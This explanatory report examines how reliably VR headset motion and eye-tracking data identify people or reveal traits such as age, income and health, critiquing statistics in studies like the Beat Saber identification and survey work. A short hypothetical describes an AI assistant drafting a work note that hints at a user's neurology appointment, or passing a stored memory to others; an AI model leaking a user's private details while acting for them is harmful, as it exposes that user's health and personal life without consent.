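# Inferring private traits from headset motion, eye tracking and conversations with AI models

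## What do headset sensors record, and what counts as inferring a trait?

A virtual reality headset is a display that sits over the eyes and replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. The headset measures the wearer's movements many times a second so that the scene can shift when they turn or step aside. Researchers have studied whether recordings of these movements can identify one person among thousands, and whether they reveal that person's age, health or state of mind. Some headsets also track the eyes, which raises the same questions. Conversations with AI models leave a record mostly of words, which can also reveal more than the person meant to share.

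In this report, an observer is anyone who receives such a record and tries to learn about the person from it. The observer often looks for a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact that people commonly keep private, such as a health condition, religion or financial distress.

### Motion and gaze streams

A typical consumer system tracks the headset and a controller in each hand. It combines motion sensors with cameras on the headset or tracking stations around the room, as *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes. The resulting motion stream is a continuous record of where each object is and which way it points. Position takes three numbers (left or right, up or down, forward or back). Orientation takes four, because software commonly stores a rotation as a quaternion, a set of four linked numbers that avoids the ambiguities of describing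 a rotation by three angles. The three objects together produce 21 numbers per frame, the format used as model input in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023). *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) counts 18 for the same measurements, because each object can move in only six independent ways, three of them rotations.

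Headsets take these measurements 60 to 144 times a second, producing 1,260 to 3,024 numbers each second. Much of the research uses recordings from Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which the player slices blocks in time to music with a virtual sword in each hand. The 55,541 players in the identification study had uploaded recordings with a median length of 2 minutes 56 seconds, so a typical recording holds roughly 220,000 to 530,000 numbers, none of which is a name, an age or a diagnosis.

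One common way to make the motion stream manageable is to cut it into short blocks and keep five statistics for each number: its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) did this with one-second blocks and then translated the statistics into everyday terms. The highest vertical position of the headset stands for the wearer's height, the sideways position of the controllers for something like arm span, and the rotations and speeds for how the person moves. Motion data is therefore partly a record of body size. A model that guesses someone's sex from it may be relying mostly on height and very little on how the person moves, which would make the result much less surprising.

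A gaze stream records where the eyes point, sometimes with pupil size and blinks. Its raw form resembles the motion stream (Jarin and colleagues stored seven numbers for each eye), but most analysis uses events that software extracts from it. *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) defines a fixation as a period in which the eye rests on one area of interest, and a saccade as the very fast jump from one fixation to the next. A standard method labels gaze data as a saccade when the direction of gaze changes faster than a set threshold, and as a fixation otherwise. *Slide to Report* (2026), a study of sickness in virtual reality, used this method and computed 14 measures, including blinks per minute, mean fixation length, peak saccade speed and the trend in pupil diameter.

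Headset eye trackers are fairly coarse. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests of one headset, the HTC Vive Pro Eye, found an average error of 1.08 to 1.23 degrees. That is about four centimetres on an object two metres away, and glasses increased the error. Pupils widen with mental effort but also react to light, so their size is a poor measure of effort unless the experimenter controls the lighting. Because people only partly control their eye movements, gaze data can be more objective than a questionnaire, which is why researchers like it, but wearers can hardly choose what to hold back.

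### Who receives the data

In the data-flow model that Nair and colleagues adopt for their study of personal attributes, motion data passes through four parties. The device measures motion and sends the data to an application, such as a game. The application uses the data to draw the next image for each eye and to work out whether the player's sword hit a block. In a multiplayer game, the application also sends the data to a server, which forwards it to the other players, whose headsets need it to draw the first player's avatar, the figure that represents a person in the virtual scene. Without the data, the image would not change when the player's head turned, and the sword and avatar would not move.

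So a player cannot decline to send motion data and still play. *Truth in Motion* (Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a social network that required users to scan their fingerprints at login and sent the scans to everyone they interacted with. The comparison fits motion better than gaze, because many headsets have no eye tracker and those that do use it for features games often do not need, such as selecting objects by looking at them or drawing the scene sharply only where the eye rests. Users' control over their data also varies by platform. Jarin and colleagues found that Meta's Quest platform checks permission for eye, face and hand-joint data, whereas applications on SteamVR, a large PC gaming platform, need no permission at the time of use.

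Each step between the headset and other players can compress or alter the data, so the device maker has the most accurate copy and a fellow player has the least accurate. Less accurate copies are easier to get, however. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, that none of the observers in this literature needs to break into anything. A developer can request the stream through the platform's programming interface. A fellow player can film an avatar and estimate its joint positions from the video. Others find a recording afterwards. For example, Beat Saber players who install a popular leaderboard add-on upload a full recording with each score so that rivals can check the score is genuine. Nair, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) assembled 4,717,215 recordings that 105,852 users had submitted voluntarily, as described in *Berkeley Open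 Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)*.

A deployed assistant, meaning an AI model in public use that converses with people, works from the messages they send, which can include questions, drafts, pasted documents and photographs. Many assistants also keep memories, which are notes or excerpts from earlier conversations that the software gives the model when the person returns. A person can connect accounts such as email, a calendar or stored files for the assistant to search or act through. A conversation contains far less data than a motion stream, but it is in plain language. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a debt collector comes close to saying that they are in debt, which a motion stream's twenty-one coordinates cannot express.

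A conversation also has a different recipient, the company that runs the assistant rather than a crowd of other players. Other people are involved mainly when the assistant writes to them or answers them on the user's behalf, and it can then accidentally include a stored memory in its reply.

### Disclosure, identification, inference and leakage

An observer can learn about a person in several ways, and privacy studies do not always distinguish between them. Marta, an invented example, is 52 and has early Parkinson's disease. Her family knows, but nobody at work does. In the evenings she plays a rhythm game under a nickname, and she uses an AI assistant for letters and planning.

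If Marta types that a neurologist diagnosed her in March, that is disclosure, because she has stated the fact and nobody has to infer it. A model can also disclose the diagnosis, for instance by including it in an email to her manager.

Suppose instead that an observer compares a recording made under Marta's nickname with recordings from virtual meetings at her workplace, and concludes that she made both. This is identification, which means matching a record to one person among a set of candidates, called the candidate set. The observer learns who the player is but nothing about her health. The match harms Marta because anything she ever said under the nickname is now linked to her name.

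Attribute inference would mean guessing from Marta's recording that she has the disease. A model trained on recordings of other players with and without a movement disorder might classify her hand movements as similar to those of the players who have one. Her recording contains no diagnosis, the guess may be wrong, and the observer may never learn her name.

Inferential leakage occurs when a message lets a reader work out private information that it doesn't state. Marta asks the assistant to tell her manager that she can't make a Thursday meeting. The assistant drafts a note that mentions a neurology appointment and asks whether Marta could stop taking the minutes by hand. The note doesn't name her disease, but a manager with a little medical knowledge could work it out from these cues. The cues are the leak, and using them to identify the disease is attribute inference.

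These distinctions matter when comparing headsets with assistants. A motion stream contains no statements, so an observer can learn from it only through identification or attribute inference. A conversation allows all four, and a careless test will count something the user told the model as an inference. Headset research has also focused mostly on identification. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 studied recognizing individuals and only eight studied health or physiology.

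### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. It means little without the chance rate, which is the accuracy expected from guessing with no information about the person. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of an observer who picks the right candidate half the time, which is no better than chance with two candidates but far better with 55,000, where the chance rate is about 0.0018%.

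Some studies let the observer make several guesses. Top-k accuracy is the share of trials in which the right answer is among the first k guesses. Suppose an observer ranks ten candidates in each of 20 trials, placing the right person first in eight trials and in the top three in 14. Top-1 accuracy is 40% and top-3 accuracy is 70%, but the accuracy expected from random guessing also rises, from 10% to 30%.

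For traits that few people have, accuracy can mislead badly. Imagine 100 players, ten of whom have some condition. A model that answers "no" for everyone is 90% accurate and finds nobody. A second model flags 12 players, and six of those really have the condition. It has made six false alarms and missed four people, so it too is 90% accurate, though it is plainly more useful to an observer. The F1 score brings out the difference. It combines precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition (6 of 12, or 50%), with recall, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (6 of 10, or 60%):

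F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero.

However, an F1 score also has to be compared with its own chance rate. In the study by Jarin and colleagues, 16 of the 20 participants described themselves as organized and four as unorganized. Answering "organized" every time, without using any sensor data, gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 89%. If F1 is instead averaged over the two groups, the same answer scores only 44%. Jarin and colleagues report F1 scores between 70% and 95% for this trait from body motion, depending on the type of application. Those scores look like strong evidence that body motion reveals the trait if the baseline is 44%, but little evidence if it is 89%.

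### Walkers as points of light

Researchers were studying what movement reveals about people decades before consumer headsets existed. Kozlowski and Cutting (1977), in *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display*, asked whether viewers could tell men from women from moving points of light alone. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978), in *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception*, describe the technique. The experimenters wrapped reflective bicycle tape around the walkers' joints, aimed bright lights at them and filmed them from the side. They then raised the contrast and lowered the brightness on a television monitor until only the tape was visible.

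In the first experiment, with three women and three men walking, viewers identified the walker's sex correctly 63% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%. Viewers can score above chance overall and still be consistently wrong about a particular person. They took one of the women for a man in 68% of trials, but judged each of the other five walkers correctly in 62% to 81% of trials. Without her, the average would have been 69%.

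Viewers who saw still images scored 46%, and Kozlowski and Cutting concluded that movement was what mattered. Later evidence has weakened that conclusion. Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023) point out in *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification* that only one of the 20 original viewers guessed that the still images showed people. When they joined the points with lines and showed walkers from the front, viewers scored 73% on moving images. Viewers scored 68% on the stills if they saw them first, and 74% if they had already watched the moving versions. At least from the front, body shape therefore seems to provide most of the information about a walker's sex, as height may in a motion stream.

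Cutting and Kozlowski also asked people to name their friends from the lights, again with six walkers. The friends were right 38% of the time, according to Nair and colleagues' identification study. Guessing among six people would be right about 17% of the time, so the friends did more than twice as well as chance. The viewers who judged sex were right 63% of the time, which beat chance by about a quarter.

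## How reliably do movement and gaze identify a person?

In the 1970s, people who identified their friends from moving points of light had to choose among only six walkers. Nair and colleagues gave a computer model a similar task with 55,541 Beat Saber players. From 100 seconds of motion, it identified the right player 94.33% of the time, compared with about 0.0018% by chance. This is very strong evidence that movement can identify a person, but it comes from one game, and most studies that test people on a different day, in a different activity or with a different headset report lower accuracy.

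### How the Beat Saber study worked

The recordings came from BeatLeader, a leaderboard add-on for player-made levels. Nair and colleagues obtained 2,669,886 recordings, with a median of 14 per player. They divided each player's recordings into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than ten minutes, and never used the same session for both training and testing. The training and test sessions almost always fell on different days. The leaderboard also held at most one recording per player on each level, so the model could not recognize people by their favourite songs.

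The model took one slice of a block at a time as input. The researchers calculated the usual five statistics for each of the 21 numbers in the motion stream, once for the second before the cut and once for the second after it, which gave 105 features per second. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the block's position, the sword's speed and how far the player was off the beat, for a total of 232 features. The extra facts help because how low a player reaches depends partly on how low the block is. In a trial with 500 players, the model identified the player from a single slice 80.1% of the time using one second of motion, 14.8% using only the 22 facts, and 93.2% using all 232 features.

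The learning program, LightGBM, builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. By the researchers' projection, a single model covering every player would have taken more than seven days to train and nearly four terabytes of memory. They built three layers of smaller models instead:

1. Ten models each learned to recognize a tenth of the players, about 5,500 people. All ten examine a new recording, and the one trained on the right player usually gives the most confident answer. This layer alone was 90.2% accurate.
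2. Ten more models did the same with the players reshuffled into new groups. The two layers tend to agree on the right player and to disagree when they are wrong, so combining their probabilities raised accuracy to 91.0%.
3. Five further models specialized in groups of players whom the first two layers often confused with each other. They brought accuracy to 94.3%.

Training used 150 slices per player, or five minutes of motion. In testing, accuracy rose from 48.45% with two seconds of motion to 73.20% with ten seconds and 92.78% with a minute, but barely improved after 100 seconds. The right player was among the model's first three guesses 97.25% of the time.

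The model misidentified roughly 3,150 people. It was right over 99.5% of the time for players with 100 or more recordings on the leaderboard, but markedly less accurate for those with five or fewer. Since five minutes of play is enough to fill the training quota, Nair and colleagues think the difference comes from practice, because experienced players have developed their own style and repeat it reliably.

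### Body, habit, equipment and room

The largest earlier study, *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020), recorded 511 people who were hardly moving. Most were visitors to a technology museum. They stood and watched five 20-second panoramic videos and answered questions after each. The researchers' model identified 95.3% of them correctly, against a chance rate of 0.2%. Headset height mattered most, and accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers shuffled those values among the recordings. The angle at which people held the controllers while resting their arms also helped. Nair and colleagues remark in *Truth in Motion* that height and arm span may have been enough to tell all 511 people apart.

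Height and reach alone would not have been enough to single out one person among 55,541. That takes about 15.8 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 55,541), because each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The eight most important features in the Beat Saber model all approximate height or reach, and together they supply about 12 bits, enough to separate some 4,000 people. Across the whole model, fixed body measurements accounted for 22.9% of the information gained, movement for 73.9% and the facts about blocks and cuts for 3.2%. Body and movement are probably less separate than these figures suggest, since longer arms also swing a sword faster.

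Other research confirms that identification depends heavily on body size and posture. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (Nair, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which Moore and colleagues replaced positions with speeds in data from virtual training sessions, removing most direct traces of body size. Accuracy fell from 89% to 32% on one dataset and from 42% to 13% on another.

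A model can also learn things that have nothing to do with the person. Most museum visitors stayed in one spot, so their position in the room could have identified them. When Miller and colleagues removed all horizontal positions, accuracy fell only to 92.5%. But nobody took the headset off between recordings, so the way it sat on each head stayed the same. In the Beat Saber study, the researchers did not include the type of headset in the model's input. The model still did better than average with the Valve Index, which tracks very precisely, and worse with Windows Mixed Reality headsets. A tracking quirk, or a floor level that the player had set a few centimetres too low, could recur every day they played and help to identify the account. A test on players who had switched headsets would show how much this matters.

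A person's height and reach would be the same on any device or application, although sitting down disguises height. Habits of movement should carry over to a new headset with similar controllers, but many are specific to one activity. A practised sword stroke, for example, has no counterpart in a virtual meeting. Tracking quirks are specific to the device, and floor errors are specific to the room. To match Marta's evening games with her work meetings, an observer would therefore have to rely mainly on her build and posture. Those might be enough to identify her among thirty colleagues, but not among 55,000 players.

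### Other days, games and headsets

Accuracy usually drops when the test recording comes from a different day. Pfeuffer, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Biometrics in VR*, had 22 people point, grab, walk and type in two sessions at least three days apart. Later papers report different accuracies for this study. Nair and colleagues give up to 40%, and *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) gives 63%. Both figures are far below the museum study's 95%, even though the museum model had 23 times as many people to choose from. The 2023 paper also lists results from other studies, which range from 98% after a 30-second break to 42% after a week. These studies differ in other ways too, but one of them tested the same method both within a session, where accuracy was 89% to 95%, and a week later, where it was 42%.

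*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test of delay. It used recordings of 183 people who took university courses in virtual reality, with eight weekly sessions of about 30 minutes spent mostly on discussion and building tasks. The model received only speeds and accelerations, so it had no direct measure of anyone's height. For the first row of the table, it was trained and tested on different parts of the same sessions. For the other two rows, it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two.

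| Test recording | Accuracy among 183 people | Estimated accuracy among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes, same session as training | 71.7% | 87.0% |
| About 5 minutes, later week | 49.2% | 68.2% |
| Two sessions of about 25 minutes, later weeks | 77.6% | 87.1% |

A delay therefore lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and ten times as much test data more than made up for it. The drop was larger when the model was trained on only one session per person. In that case it identified 79 of the 183 people within the same session and only 20 in a different one. Training on several short sessions worked better than training on a few long ones, presumably because the model could learn what stays the same from week to week.

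Accuracy kept falling as the weeks passed. Miller and colleagues measured how often the model ranked the right person above one other person chosen at random. Chance would give 50%, and they estimated 86.3% after one week and 74.4% after seven. They also describe an experiment by a different group, led by Robert Miller, that found no effect for delays of a few days but lower accuracy after 7 to 18 months. So motion seems to be a less permanent identifier than a fingerprint, though it lasts long enough to be useful to an observer. The Beat Saber result probably held up across days because players repeat the same few movements and because the model could use height and reach.

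Identification also works in less repetitive games. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports accuracy above 80% in each of four commercial games, and about 98% in two of them, using movement and network traffic together. Traffic alone gave about 80%, so an observer on the network might not need the motion data. In *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026), Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues used recordings of 71 people playing Half-Life: Alyx, an action game that mixes walking, shooting and puzzles. They trained models on one day's play and tested them on different chapters played on another day. The models ranked the right player higher when the test recordings were longer.

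Recognizing someone in one application from recordings made in another is harder, and Nair and colleagues say they have not shown it. Miller and colleagues' museum model scored 89% to 91% when it was trained on video watching and tested on questionnaires, or the reverse, but both tasks took place in one sitting with the same headset. Rack and colleagues provide better evidence with a model that, according to Frizzo and colleagues, identified people across five games with 78.5% accuracy. Some of what identifies a person evidently carries over between games, though less than a single-game study would suggest.

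Frizzo and colleagues cite another experiment by Robert Miller's group, which tested changes of headset by comparing recordings from an Oculus Quest, an HTC Vive and a Vive Cosmos. Its equal error rates ranged from 1.38% to 7.78%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. An error of 1.38% is small for deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, but in a search through all 55,541 Beat Saber players it would produce about 770 false matches.

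A model can still identify people from poor-quality motion data. Nair and colleagues took the 500 Beat Saber players with the most recordings, trained a model on 400 recordings from each and tested it on 50 later ones. In separate tests, they added random errors with a standard deviation of two metres, cut the rate to one frame a second, rounded every value to the nearest metre, or kept only one of the four numbers that describe the left hand's rotation. Single samples often became harder to recognize, but the model still identified all 500 players when it combined many samples from each. These players are among the most heavily recorded in the world, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a model could identify someone observed for a single evening.

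### Gaze

*Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) is the largest available study of gaze. It covers 9,202 people, who followed targets such as a jumping dot in a headset comparable to the Meta Quest Pro. The study mainly tests verification, or checking whether a recording belongs to one claimed person, as when a headset unlocks for its owner. The best model compared two 20-second recordings. At a setting that let through one impostor in 50,000, it rejected the right person 2.4% of the time.

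Much of this accuracy comes from the shape of the eye rather than the way it moves. An eye tracker can estimate two lines for each eye. The optical axis runs through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. The visual axis runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to whatever the person is looking at. The angle between them varies from person to person, and the headset estimates it in a short calibration at the start. The equal error rate was 3.73% with only the visual axes of both eyes, 0.08% with the visual and optical axes, and 0.27% with only the difference between the two axes.

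Each participant calibrated the headset only once, so both of their recordings contained the same estimate of that angle, including any error in it. A fresh calibration on another day would give a slightly different estimate. A comparable model given only the direction of gaze did much worse, failing to recognize the right person 93.1% of the time at the one-in-50,000 setting. Lohr and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be optimistic because each participant's recordings came from a single session, although they cite earlier work in which gaze patterns stayed recognizable for up to three years.

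### The size of the candidate set

Verification compares a recording with only one person, but identification gets harder with each added candidate, because a stranger may match the recording better than the right person does. If each stranger independently had a 1% chance of being the better match, the observer would be right 91% of the time among 10 people but only 37% among 100. Real accuracy falls more slowly because errors cluster in recordings that resemble many people, while other recordings resemble hardly anyone. In the classroom study, cutting the set from 183 people to 30 would have raised accuracy on the five-minute recordings from later weeks by an estimated 19 percentage points.

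As Lohr and colleagues enlarged the candidate set from 250 people to 5,000, the equal error rate for verification stayed between 0.41% and 0.45%, but the share of people identified correctly kept falling. Extrapolating from this decline, they estimated that identification by gaze might do no better than chance among about 148,000 people, and concluded that gaze alone cannot identify people in a large enough group.

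The decline is well established, but the figure of 148,000 is uncertain because other curves the researchers fitted to the same points put the limit anywhere from 32,000 to 200 billion. All these curves eventually reach zero because of their mathematical form, whereas an observer with even slightly useful information would keep doing better than chance. The experiment also used a much weaker model than the one that produced the headline result, with an equal error rate about ten times as high.

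Studies of headset motion are hard to compare unless they state how many candidates there were. In the 50 papers on privacy defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, the number of participants ranged from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61. They recommend that researchers report accuracy for several sizes of candidate set. Even a study of 300 people can do this by testing on smaller groups of its participants.

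### Why the observer needs an earlier recording

To identify a person from motion, all of these methods need an earlier recording of that person with a label, such as a name or an account. The model can only choose among the labels it has, so if Marta's recordings were missing from the training data, a simple classifier would still return the player who moved most like her.

Nair and colleagues tested whether their system could detect such cases. They ran a simplified version, with two of the three layers, on 555 players from the training data and 555 new ones. It classed 93.3% of the first group and 8.1% of the second as known. Most real searches would involve a much larger share of strangers. Among 10,000 players of whom only 100 were in the training data, the same rates would flag about 93 known players and about 800 strangers, so about nine in ten flags would be false. A stricter threshold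 would reduce false flags but miss more of the known players.

*Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) describes account linking as a known risk of headset motion. In account linking, an observer matches recordings that one person made under separate anonymous identities, which doesn't require knowing the person's legal name. If the observer learns the name behind one identity, it applies to all of them.

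The leaderboard already gives an observer labelled recordings of Beat Saber players. To identify most other headset users, an observer would first have to record them under a known identity, perhaps in a work meeting. Identification would then depend on how much of their movement stays the same in another application, on another day and possibly with another headset. Studies have tested each of these changes, but mostly one at a time and with far fewer than 55,541 people.

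## How reliably do movement and gaze reveal health, emotion and background?

Movement reveals facts about people much less reliably than it identifies them. A model can pick one Beat Saber player out of 55,541. In the largest study of personal attributes, a model using the same kind of data could tell players with a diagnosed mental health condition from other players only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Models infer body measurements and age more accurately. Scores for income, country and other background facts can look high, but they may depend on age or equipment. The evidence on emotion comes from very small samples.

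Researchers have also studied personal attributes far less often than recognition. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 studied recognition, eight health and physiology, eight demographic facts such as age or income, seven cognitive or emotional states, and three behaviour, intentions or preferences. (The counts add up to more than 62 because seven papers covered more than one topic.) The review points out that researchers can often retrain a model that identifies people to predict gender just by changing the labels. But labels for personal attributes are harder to get, because every leaderboard recording comes with an account name, while somebody has to ask players about their health.

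### The survey of Beat Saber players

Nair and colleagues asked about health directly, in a survey of about 50 questions that also covered age, income, height, politics and usual footwear, among other things. The leaderboard BeatLeader invited its users to take the survey from 15 April to 1 May 2023, and 1,006 people replied. The health questions were broad. One asked whether the person had ever been diagnosed with a physical disability or other physical health condition, and another asked the same about mental health. A "yes" to the first could mean asthma, a missing finger or a back injury from years ago. Every question was optional, but all 1,006 people appear in the results as a yes or a no on both, so those who skipped a question were probably counted as a no.

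The researchers turned each attribute into a choice between two groups, such as people who had never married and everyone else. For measurements such as height, they usually left out people in the middle of the range. The height test covered only 191 of the 838 people who had given their height. A high score on that test means the model can tell short people from tall ones, which is easier than estimating an average person's height.

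The model was a transformer, a neural network that can relate any moment in a sequence to any other. It received the first 1,024 frames of each recording, or roughly 7 to 17 seconds of movement. The researchers used up to 100 recent recordings per player. In each round of testing, they tested the model on ten people from each group, used another ten from each group to choose the best stage of training, and trained it on everyone else. They measured the share of recordings the model classified correctly and, after averaging its output over all of each person's recordings, the share of people it classified correctly.

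The figures differ between versions of the paper. In the version of 2 June 2023, Nair and colleagues tested 45 attributes on 20 people each and inferred 37 of them better than chance when they counted by recording. Their 10 June version covers 50 attributes, each tested in three to seven rounds, with 20 people drawn for each round. It lists 46 attributes above chance by recording and 41 by person. The abstract of their 2024 workshop paper gives only "over 40", which agrees with the 10 June version.

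### A hundred recordings of the same person

Counting each recording as a separate result makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the roughly 2,000 recordings in each round came from only 20 people. If one of them stands and reaches like most of the players who reported a health condition, the model will tend to give the same answer for all of that person's 100 or so recordings. If that answer is right, it adds about 100 correct results to the score, though it shows only that the model was right about one person.

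The scores in the 10 June version indicate that the model evidently misjudged the same people repeatedly. It judged age correctly in 64.9% of recordings. If each recording had given it an independent 64.9% chance of being right, the majority of a person's 100 recordings would have given the right answer for more than 99% of people. The model was actually right about 78.3% of people. For country, the expected score on the same assumption is about 98%, and the actual score was 81.7%.

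A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated measurements is worth:

effective number = total recordings / (1 + (recordings per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the model's results are across one person's recordings. When ρ is 0, the result on one recording is unrelated to the result on the next. When ρ is 1, the model gets either all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong. The table applies the formula to a model that classifies 55% of 2,000 recordings correctly, with 100 recordings from each of 20 people.

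| ρ | Effective number of trials | Probability of scoring at least 55% by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | about 4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 183 | about 9% |
| 0.5 | 40 | about 32% |
| 1 | 20 | about 41% |

The score for mental health conditions, counted by recording, was 52.6%. The paper lists the probability of getting such a score by guessing as below 0.001, but that calculation treats all 10,000 pooled recordings as independent. Even a slight similarity between recordings of the same person can make such a result unremarkable. The results for the 37 attributes in the earlier version have the same problem, so they are weak evidence that the model could infer those attributes in people it had never seen.

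The score by recording is still useful for estimating what an observer could learn from a single short encounter, such as one multiplayer game. By this estimate, the observer could learn almost nothing about a mental health condition.

### Testing the scores person by person

A fairer test counts each person once and uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability that guessing would do at least as well as the model. With 20 people, guessing gets 17 or more right about 0.13% of the time. The table gives exact probabilities for the attributes that have raised the most concern. For the later version, it treats every test as a separate person, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

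| Attribute | 2 June version, 20 people | Probability by guessing | 10 June version | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 85% | 0.0013 | 78.3% of 60 tests | below 0.0001 |
| Income | 85% | 0.0013 | 68.8% of 80 tests | 0.0005 |
| Sex | 65% | 0.13 | 63.0% of 100 tests | 0.006 |
| Physical disability or condition | 60% | 0.25 | 62.0% of 100 tests | 0.01 |
| Mental disability or condition | 55% | 0.41 | 63.0% of 100 tests | 0.006 |

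In the earlier version, the results for sex and for both health questions are indistinguishable from guessing. That version also gives probabilities that are too small for attributes scoring 80% and 90%; the correct values are 0.0059 and 0.0002, respectively.

The results for age and income look much better, but these were two of 45 attributes tested. Researchers commonly treat a result as significant if guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time. With 20 people, that takes at least 15 correct answers, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. So if movement contained no information about any of the 45 attributes, about one would still be expected to pass. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0011. A score of 18 out of 20 meets that stricter threshold, while 17 just misses it.

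The later version strengthens the evidence that age can be inferred. It also shows that the first scores were unstable, since accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for income and rose by eight for mental health. Changes of that size are unsurprising, because 17 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 97%.

For 50 attributes, the corrected threshold is 0.001, and 19 attributes meet it:

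- seven describe the body: height, weight, foot size, wingspan, the length of each arm, and handedness;
- three concern equipment and how the player holds it;
- four concern time spent playing Beat Saber, other rhythm games and sport;
- the remaining five are age, country, income, employment and marital status.

None of the health questions is on the list. Wearing glasses or contact lenses scored 65%, playing while intoxicated 64%, recent COVID-19 55% and colour blindness 52%. Physical fitness also scored 55%. That test covered so few people (78) that they must have come from the two ends of a five-point scale, which means the model could barely tell players who called their fitness far below average from those who called it far above.

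This correction is strict and will miss some real effects. The health results, with 62% or 63% of people classified correctly, are suggestive, and a larger study might well confirm them. But the tests also have faults that inflate the results.

One problem is that the rounds drew on the same pool of people. The test for the distance between the pupils pooled 80 results, although only 67 people were eligible, so the researchers must have counted some of them more than once. The problem is worse in the test for experience with other virtual reality rhythm games, which only 27 people in the survey had. With 20 of them held back in each round, the model had at most seven such players to learn from. The researchers filled out the training data by drawing 10,000 recordings from each group, but repeating seven people's recordings adds no new people. The attribute scored 68.8%, which puts it among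 the 19.

The number of rounds is another reason for doubt. Every attribute that scored 70% or more had three rounds, while the rest had at least four. The paper does not explain why. If the researchers added rounds where a result was still unclear, those attributes had extra chances to reach significance, and the usual calculation understates the risk of a false positive.

At least one row also contains a clear error. The paper gives a probability of 0.044 for political orientation's score of 58 out of 100, but the exact value is 0.067. This reduces the number of attributes above chance by person from 41 to 40, even before correcting for the number of tests.

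Nair and colleagues checked whether their results as a whole could be due to chance. They gave the trained models randomly generated inputs in place of real movements and compared the 50 resulting scores with the real ones. The real scores were clearly higher (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that movement is related to some of the attributes, but it doesn't show which ones or why.

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data*, Nair (2023) calls the study of 50 attributes a "preliminary investigation" of which ones a model can infer with better than random accuracy. He and his colleagues deliberately chose attributes ranging from those that experts thought obviously inferable, such as height, to those they thought merely possible to infer, such as footwear. They used one general model for all 50 rather than looking for the best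 method for each. A dedicated model might do better on a particular health condition, so the low scores do not set an upper limit on accuracy.

### Age, equipment and other indirect routes

A model can also predict an attribute better than chance when that attribute has no effect on movement. Nair and colleagues warn that "hidden correlations" may explain some of their results. They write that employment and marital status probably don't affect how people move, but both are related to age, which does. Such correlations may hold for people in general or only for the players who answered the survey, and the researchers could not tell which was true for each attribute.

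The survey sample makes this a serious concern. Of the people who answered the relevant questions, 93% had never married, 54% were students and 64% had earned less than $10,000 in the previous year. In a group like that, an older person is much more likely to be married, employed and better paid.

A model could get an income score close to the study's 68.8% by estimating age alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can tell younger players from older ones 80% of the time, that 85% of the younger players have low incomes and that 85% of the older ones have higher incomes. Guessing income only from the model's estimate of age would then be right 71% of the time (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15).

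The model may also have inferred some traits from people's equipment. It recognized the type of controller for 85.0% of people and the type of headset for 76.7%. It could tell whether the player's computer was a laptop or a desktop 70.0% of the time, the same as its accuracy for ethnicity. A laptop does not change how anyone swings a sword, so the data must reflect something about the hardware or the kind of person who owns it. Nair and colleagues kept each recording at its original frame rate, which could vary with the headset and computer. Expensive equipment might hint at income, and brands popular in one region might hint at country.

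The choice of songs could also matter. Players can choose from more than 100,000 user-made levels, each with its own sequence of swings. If players in one country prefer certain songs, a model could identify their country by recognizing the openings of those songs rather than a national style of movement. The study did not compare players on the same levels, or players of the same age with the same headset, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

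Nair and colleagues consider the results concerning whatever the cause, and they are right about some observers. An advertiser who wants to reach well-paid Beat Saber players does not care whether the model found them through their age. However, an inference that depends on the mix of people in a sample can fail when the mix changes. Marta is 52, and only 17 of the 585 people counted in the age results were 50 or older. Her colleagues all have jobs, so a model that has learned to associate older players with employment could not use age to distinguish who among them is employed.

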